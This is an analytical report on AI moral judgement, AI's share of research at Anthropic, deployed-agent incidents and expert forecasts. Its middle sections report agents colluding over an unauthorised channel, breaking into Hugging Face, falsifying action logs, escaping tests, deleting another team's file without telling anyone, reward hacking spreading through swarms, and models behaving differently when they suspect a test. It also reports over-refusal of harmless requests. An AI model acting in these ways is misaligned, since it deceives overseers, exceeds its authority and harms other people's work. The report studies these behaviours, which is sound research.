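Luna would score among the best models on an ordinary check for yes-no bias, although it had the largest hidden bias. Letting the models reason first reduced the largest biases but did not remove them all. The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view. This is a problem for advice, because people mostly ask about hard cases.

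Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the answers. Of about 23,000 answers, 97.5 percent gave a clear decision. These decisions largely agreed with the views the same models had expressed on rating scales. So these models have fairly stable views on familiar dilemmas, but forcing them to answer yes or no can misrepresent those views.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' choices fit any ranking of moral values in *Do large language models rank moral values?* Suppose a model must choose between military targets, and judges that distressing onlookers is worse than betraying allies, betraying allies worse than destroying a shrine, and destroying a shrine worse than distressing onlookers. No ranking fits these three judgements, so the model can't have reached them by consistently avoiding the worse wrong.

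Wasson and colleagues gave five models 12 sets of such choices each. The choices fitted a single ranking at least weakly in 36 of the 60 sets, and decisively in only eight. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's answers, the averages hid most of the effect of order. Four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But if a model calls one act worse 90 percent of the time when the acts are presented in one order and 30 percent in the other, the average of 60 percent looks like a mild, steady preference that the model doesn't have. However, the experiment recorded the models' first word, before any reasoning, so it measured something like snap judgements. People's moral choices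 also change with order and framing.

### Good reasons as well as good verdicts

Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, wrote a paper in *Nature* with Google DeepMind researchers about how to test whether AI does more than give plausible answers to moral questions. As he explained to UAB Reporter (2026), moral performance means producing appropriate answers, while moral competence means producing them because of the considerations that matter. Models have been trained on nearly every published dilemma and the commentary on it, so testers need new cases. They should also vary the details. A model's verdict on a lie to one's spouse should depend on whether the lie protects a surprise party, but not on whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

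The philosopher Seth Lazar is more optimistic. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should cover, and leading models' essays covered only about 60 to 75 percent of the points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the models and the philosophers were given different tasks. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write checklists, these covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points and included many relevant points that the philosophers had left out.

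That is good evidence that models can recognise moral considerations. But four much smaller models covered 81 to 86 percent, so either this ability is easy to acquire or the test doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that irrelevant material changed the number of moral features that eight models listed but not what the features were. Yet Zhu and Lazar cite *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), in which incidental emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. A model may therefore identify the right facts and still give a verdict that is affected by irrelevant ones.

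### From judging to acting

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar separates understanding moral reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says his own research has mostly studied understanding. Several experiments have found gaps between models' stated values and their choices. Experimenters can test action directly by setting up situations in which behaving well lowers a model's payoff. For example, *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) puts models in repeated games in which each player can gain by letting the others down.

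Lazar's group also tested whether models would help users get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's models refused nearly as often in these cases as when refusal was justified. Grok usually helped in both kinds of case. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them somewhat better. Lazar blames training rather than a lack of ability, so a model may be able to recognise a bad rule and still enforce it.

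### Can one moral judge rank above another?

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels. Moral judges can then be more or less accurate, and a machine could in principle be the most accurate of all. But there is no agreed set of correct answers to check its judgements against. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole theories.

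Moral realism implies that when two judges contradict each other, at least one is wrong. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two OpenAI models answered when asked, 1,000 times each, whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing other people. GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini said yes 40 percent of the time. Because models can differ this much, a person who wanted to defer to AI on such questions would first have to choose a model.

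Sentimentalists tie morality to feelings such as sympathy and indignation. On one version of this view, an act is wrong if well-informed, impartial people would disapprove of it. A machine without feelings might predict that disapproval better than most people can, much as a colour-blind person can match a shade of red with a measuring instrument. On a stricter version, to judge an act wrong is to feel a certain way about it, so a machine that feels nothing makes no moral judgements, however well it predicts disapproval. Lazar asks whether a morally competent machine without feelings would refute sentimentalism.

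Another view is that a moral judge must be able to answer for a verdict and take the blame if it is wrong. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it. A machine could still give better advice than a person who has all three, just as a medical handbook can be more accurate than a doctor without being a better doctor.

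Lazar tries to avoid choosing between these theories. He asks whether an answer is well reasoned and within the range that a society with many moral outlooks can accept. This gives only a partial ranking: a judge who contradicts himself ranks below a similar judge who is consistent, but two consistent judges with different priorities may not be rankable. Lazar thinks the best models probably already reason about morality better than the median person. That is plausible for short written cases, which are nearly all that anyone has tested. But whoever writes up a case has already picked out most of the relevant facts for the model.

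### Must a machine be conscious to surpass people?

Signorelli (2018) sets a much higher standard in *Can Computers Become Conscious and Overcome Humans?*. He argues that to surpass humans, a machine must exceed what is distinctive about them, including their ability to combine reason and emotion in moral decisions. He proposes testing machines with moral dilemmas. In one, the machine must give the last place in a lifeboat to either a healthy young dog or a sick, injured old man. No answer counts as correct, so the machine is judged on whether it decides through self-reflection, empathy and a sense of its own confidence, which he considers closely tied to consciousness. He concludes that computers will never completely exceed human abilities, or that a machine that did so would no longer be a computer.

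A practical problem with the test is that testers see the machine's answers but not how it reached them. A language model trained on many human discussions of moral dilemmas can describe doubt and sympathy whether or not it has either.

The worry about strong AI doesn't require a machine to surpass people in everything that makes them human, though Signorelli may be right about what that would take. He accepts that machines unlike brains may exceed some human abilities. He also allows that a conscious machine might develop a morality of its own that does not put humans at the centre, so consciousness would not guarantee safety.

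### What good verdicts would mean for safety

Reliable moral verdicts would make some accidents less likely. For instance, a model with good moral judgement could object to a plan that drains a river to grow more grain. Lazar adds that people cannot check everything AI agents do, so any automatic monitor will need moral judgement too. The monitor only has to judge correctly what it observes, without caring about morality itself. But if it must answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable", it may have the biases that Huang measured.

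Good moral judgements would not show that an AI system has good goals. If the orthogonality thesis is correct, a system could understand human morality perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict what people will object to and hide it from them. Its skill at moral reasoning could also add to its power. Aharoni and colleagues warn that people may uncritically accept harmful guidance from a system if they think its moral reasoning is better than their own.

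## What deployed AI systems have done

Records of AI at work help show whether AI is overtaking people in important work and whether its conduct gives cause for concern. Exams cannot settle either question. The most detailed records come from the AI companies, which use their newest systems before anyone else does. The companies collect much of this evidence about themselves.

### Who writes Anthropic's code

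In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. According to The Decoder, the share was low before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and had passed 80 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's engineers also each shipped about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024 and, by the filing's count, more than 45 times as much in the third. If the filing counts code the same way throughout and humans still wrote 10 percent of it, each engineer would be writing more than 4.5 times as much as in 2024. That is hard to believe, because engineers now mostly direct and review. Either Claude's share is well above 90 percent, or the amount of code has become a poor measure of work.

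Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains why research may not speed up as much as code output. If other work takes up half of every project, even instant coding would only double the number of projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means engineers now write code they would once have skipped. Some of it is surely useful, but a reader replied to Kwa that easier coding can let a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

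### Who leads the research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. A generous rater would inflate every month's figure, so the size of the rise is more trustworthy than the 26 percent, if the company rated both months the same way. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

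Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people still choose the goals, while Claude carries out well-specified work. People also review code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the bottleneck. The same article describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Models have shown little taste in choosing projects, which is a bigger decision, but choosing next steps is a large part of daily research.

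The results of this work have grown much less than the amount of code. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, based on an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did earlier (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

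METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI had not yet made research twice as fast, while the private version put its central estimate of the speedup just below twofold and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

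Staff surveys cannot replace such data. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of employees about their use of the models. METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the survey's small sample and wording, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. Developers in METR's 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed-up.

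### Adoption outside the laboratories

If AI spreads as electricity did, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, most organisations will need decades to reorganise around it. Sales of AI have grown much faster than that. Willison (2026) quotes Financial Times figures that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July 2026, up from $47 billion in May, and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. But factory owners bought generators long before they gained much from them, so this spending shows that organisations have begun to adopt AI but does not show that they have benefited from it.

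Data on jobs are older and less clear. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied American payroll records and found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. That year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or working hours in Denmark. The two findings are compatible if companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners without changing the pay or hours of existing staff. Neither study covers 2026, when agents became far more capable.

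Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 suggests why the effects might be uneven. Claude could do large parts of some jobs, such as data entry and database design, but its success rate fell as tasks got longer. So far, slow diffusion seems to describe the economy as a whole reasonably well, but not software. Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI in less than two years, though few companies are as well placed to do so, since it makes the AI, employs experts in using it, and can test much of the output automatically.

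### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings.

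OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks because of a flaw in the test, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

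The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks. At least one considered it malicious and refused to take part. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and they had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records that the investigators examined. They did this because they expected OpenAI to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had apparently set up no such check, so a cheat they had found within hours would have worked, and the attack gained them nothing.

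The investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it made no important redactions beyond those the text mentions.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, had already concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had agents escape from test environments. It adds that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create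 fake identities online. AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and delayed some larger training runs until late August. It also now requires new models to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before it uses them internally. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

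### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security company, gives many models the same tasks and counts how often they cheat. It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

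The test has 25 scenarios, and the company repeats each variant five times. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
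| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the difference between 0.8 and 4.1 percent may not mean much, but the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be luck. Some of the most capable agents cheat least, so frequent cheating is not an unavoidable result of building capable agents. Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day with GPT-6.2 Astra would have about 80 cases of cheating daily, though ordinary work probably offers fewer temptations than a test designed to provide them.

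How often agents cheat when working alone may also be a poor guide to how they behave in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too, and 34 percent did so even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. This could help explain how so many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within days, although Vaid's experiments did not involve that incident.

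User complaints give some idea of how agents behave in everyday use. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. The most common complaint, in 43 percent of reports, is that the agent was overeager, and 17 percent describe destructive actions. A language model rated 79 percent of the reports as negligible or minor and 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did as it was told. These figures can't show how often agents misbehave, because we don't know how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

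### Divergent goals or engineering faults

People who worry about strong AI can point out that the agents at OpenAI behaved much like Omohundro's chess robot. Nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face, but breaking into its computers seemed a useful step towards their narrow goal. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, often because they thought they were already disqualified, so pursuing a good individual score doesn't explain everything they did.

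The sceptical explanation is that OpenAI made ordinary mistakes. It gave agents impossible tasks, connected them through a shared system that was not built to keep users apart, and trained models to score well. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted lasting power over people, and their activity declined after many of their runs ended. The faults also look fixable, since OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra before release and its successor has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table.

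Both explanations can be true at once. A fault in training can teach a model to care more about passing than about the task, which gives it a goal that its developers did not intend. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If cheating is a collection of separate faults, fixing each one should make agents safer everywhere. If it comes from a general tendency to seek approval or reward, it should reappear wherever developers have not looked. Cawley (2026) makes the second prediction in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Research that Anthropic published in August, which InternetUA cites, gives this prediction some support, because models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

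Investigators could learn more by tracing an incident to its causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. For now, the Hugging Face attack is good evidence that capable agents will break rules and cooperate without permission to reach a narrow goal, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if they could harm people on a large scale.

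### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. A model that finds a loophole may appear to have solved a hard problem that it cannot solve, so some claims that AI has surpassed people could overstate its ability unless someone has checked how it got the answers.

Tests can understate how often models misbehave, because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. AISI reported in December 2026 that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 20 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time during testing, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 1.8 percent,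 while users whose tasks never make it suspect a test will see a rate of 20 percent.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and cheated because of it. A model may also mention that it could be in a test without acting on that thought. Still, a low cheating rate is weaker evidence of safety when the model can recognise tests. Comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work requires data that mostly only AI companies have.

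## What experts, forecasters and the public expect

Employees of AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't, so their expectations may be informative. The expectations of other AI researchers and of people with a good record of prediction may be informative too. But a survey shows only what people believe. How well those beliefs predict what AI will do depends on who answered, how the questions were worded, and how well similar people have predicted AI before.

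### The surveys of AI researchers

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. Grace's team asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In a survey a year earlier, the 50 percent date was 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which gave researchers a reason to change their minds, but the thirteen-year shift also shows that the estimate was never very firm.

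The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too. The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

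The researchers also divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of such machines on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results:

| Effect on humanity | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, including extinction | 5% | 9% |

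On average, researchers thought good outcomes about twice as likely as bad ones, but few dismissed the worst case. Thirty-eight percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. When asked specifically about extinction or severe disempowerment, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent gave it more than a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording, according to the study, as quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

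Only about 15 percent of the invited researchers took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. If 40 percent of respondents saw a serious risk, and such people were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the share among all those invited would be about 18 percent. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and a commenter on an AI Impacts post finds a threefold effect implausibly large because the invitation described the survey as being about "progress in AI". An earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom had a clearer problem. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of its 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

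In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But "current approaches" is vague. Developers have since combined larger models with more training by reward, longer reasoning and better tools for agents, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is scaling or something new. The survey gives reason to doubt that larger models alone will produce AGI, but it is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

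### When forecasters expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first surveys and wrote long explanations, so their answers are more considered than most poll responses.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then estimated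 when that agreement would come, assuming it does.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80 percent gives rough overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Experts therefore think AGI becomes more likely than not in the late 2050s.

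The institute's question is about what panelists will agree on, which is slightly different from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* contained a misreading of answers to an earlier question of this kind, and was corrected after readers pointed it out. The definition also makes the concern a later one, because AGI would be delayed if people kept their lead in a single occupation, however far ahead machines were in all the others.

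Individual forecasters keep revising their dates for AGI, which shows how unsettled the question is. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows several of them, since a survey average can change merely because different people answered. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

Anthropic's staff expect much faster AI progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), adds that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff took part in August, and that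 the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

The groups therefore disagree mainly about the speed of progress. Staff use the newest models constantly and may see improvement earlier than others. But they chose to work at a company that expects rapid progress, many of them would profit from it, and much of their work is programming, where AI has advanced fastest. The survey can't show how much each of these factors contributes to the disagreement.

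### Probabilities of doom

People who work on AI often state a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects estimates ranging from 0 percent (LeCun) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy), with Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

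These numbers don't all measure the same thing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for estimating it. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), for example, Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He can therefore seem about twice as worried if only the second figure is quoted.

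### Why informed people disagree

Sceptics may be unconvinced because they don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses. He found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people can always turn off. Others expect it to become an agent that seeks to preserve itself and may escape control. The first group knew less about the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is the main reason for expecting a capable agent to resist being turned off.

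Field suggests that teaching the basic concepts would help. But the correlation could also exist because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Only about a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship. Still, 77 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

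The Forecasting Research Institute tested the explanation more directly in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts in the field, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. After many hours of reading and discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other.

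The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether a group such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. METR has since concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. This finding is similar to the crux, but the study gives little reason to think it would bring the two sides together.

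Lack of information was therefore not the main cause of the disagreement. The two groups expected similar things by 2030 but differed more about later decades and about who had the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before predicting something that had never happened, while the concerned group thought a new and more capable kind of agent would be dangerous unless someone showed otherwise. Much of the dispute was about how soon and how severe the harm might be. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms from AI, such as a large fall in population, the estimates were much closer, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group.

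The exchange had only 22 participants, so it can't show how most experts would respond. It also took place before AI agents could do much, so it would be worth repeating now.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts have a better record of forecasting AGI than is suggested by the common joke that they always say it is twenty years away. In a 1972 poll at University College London, most respondents expected human-level machine intelligence to take fifty years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), and that forecast proved correct.

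Most recent forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table gives some of Todd's examples. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

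| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, Grace's group surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers again. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. He writes that AI seems to have solved one, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, about 28 years before the researchers' estimate. Todd had put the chance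 of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

By Todd's account, the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months mostly happened within six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled bold predictions as correct. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that AI would replace radiologists by 2021. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code in 2025 also failed. It came true at Anthropic in 2026, which fits Todd's rule, but not across the software industry. The ledger covers only a few famous claims, so its 20 percent success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

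*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than has occurred. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Progress has therefore been slower than the boldest forecasts, though still faster than most experts expected.

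Todd's examples cover a short period and are not independent tests, because one unexpectedly good generation of models can beat forecasts on mathematics, programming and revenue at once. Most forecasters did correctly expect little effect on GDP and employment by now. So far, people have underestimated what AI would be able to do and been about right on how slowly it would change the economy. This record is a reason to think 2050 is more likely to be too late than too early for the abilities in the institute's definition, but it doesn't test anyone's forecasts of catastrophe.

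### The public, the letters and the insiders

In June 2026, 52 percent of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent that they were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50 and 10 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. In a September poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). News coverage that month of insiders' warnings may have influenced the answers.

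Americans' most common fear about AI was job loss, not extinction, when Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 of them in late 2025. Job loss worried 64 percent, and 56 percent feared becoming mentally dependent on AI, the second most common fear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 73 percent of experts but only 23 percent of the public are positive about AI's effect on jobs. The public also expects slower progress than experts do, so its greater worry can't come from a belief that superintelligence is near. People can reasonably fear losing their jobs to a machine that is less capable than they are but much cheaper.

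Open letters show that serious people hold a view, but not how widely it is held. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signatories choose themselves, and nobody counts the colleagues who read a letter and declined. A signature also doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks disaster is, because a person might sign if even a small risk seems worth preventing.

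The employees' letter and the warnings of September 2026 weaken the objection that only outsiders who don't understand the technology are afraid of it. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

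A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it, such as a well-paid job. Most insiders stay in their jobs, however, so self-interest is as good a reason for caution about their statements as about those of company leaders.

Researchers may be becoming more supportive of slowing AI development. When Grace asked researchers in 2023 what pace of AI progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, 35 percent of those who answered wanted slower progress and 38 percent wanted faster. In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the size of any change is uncertain.

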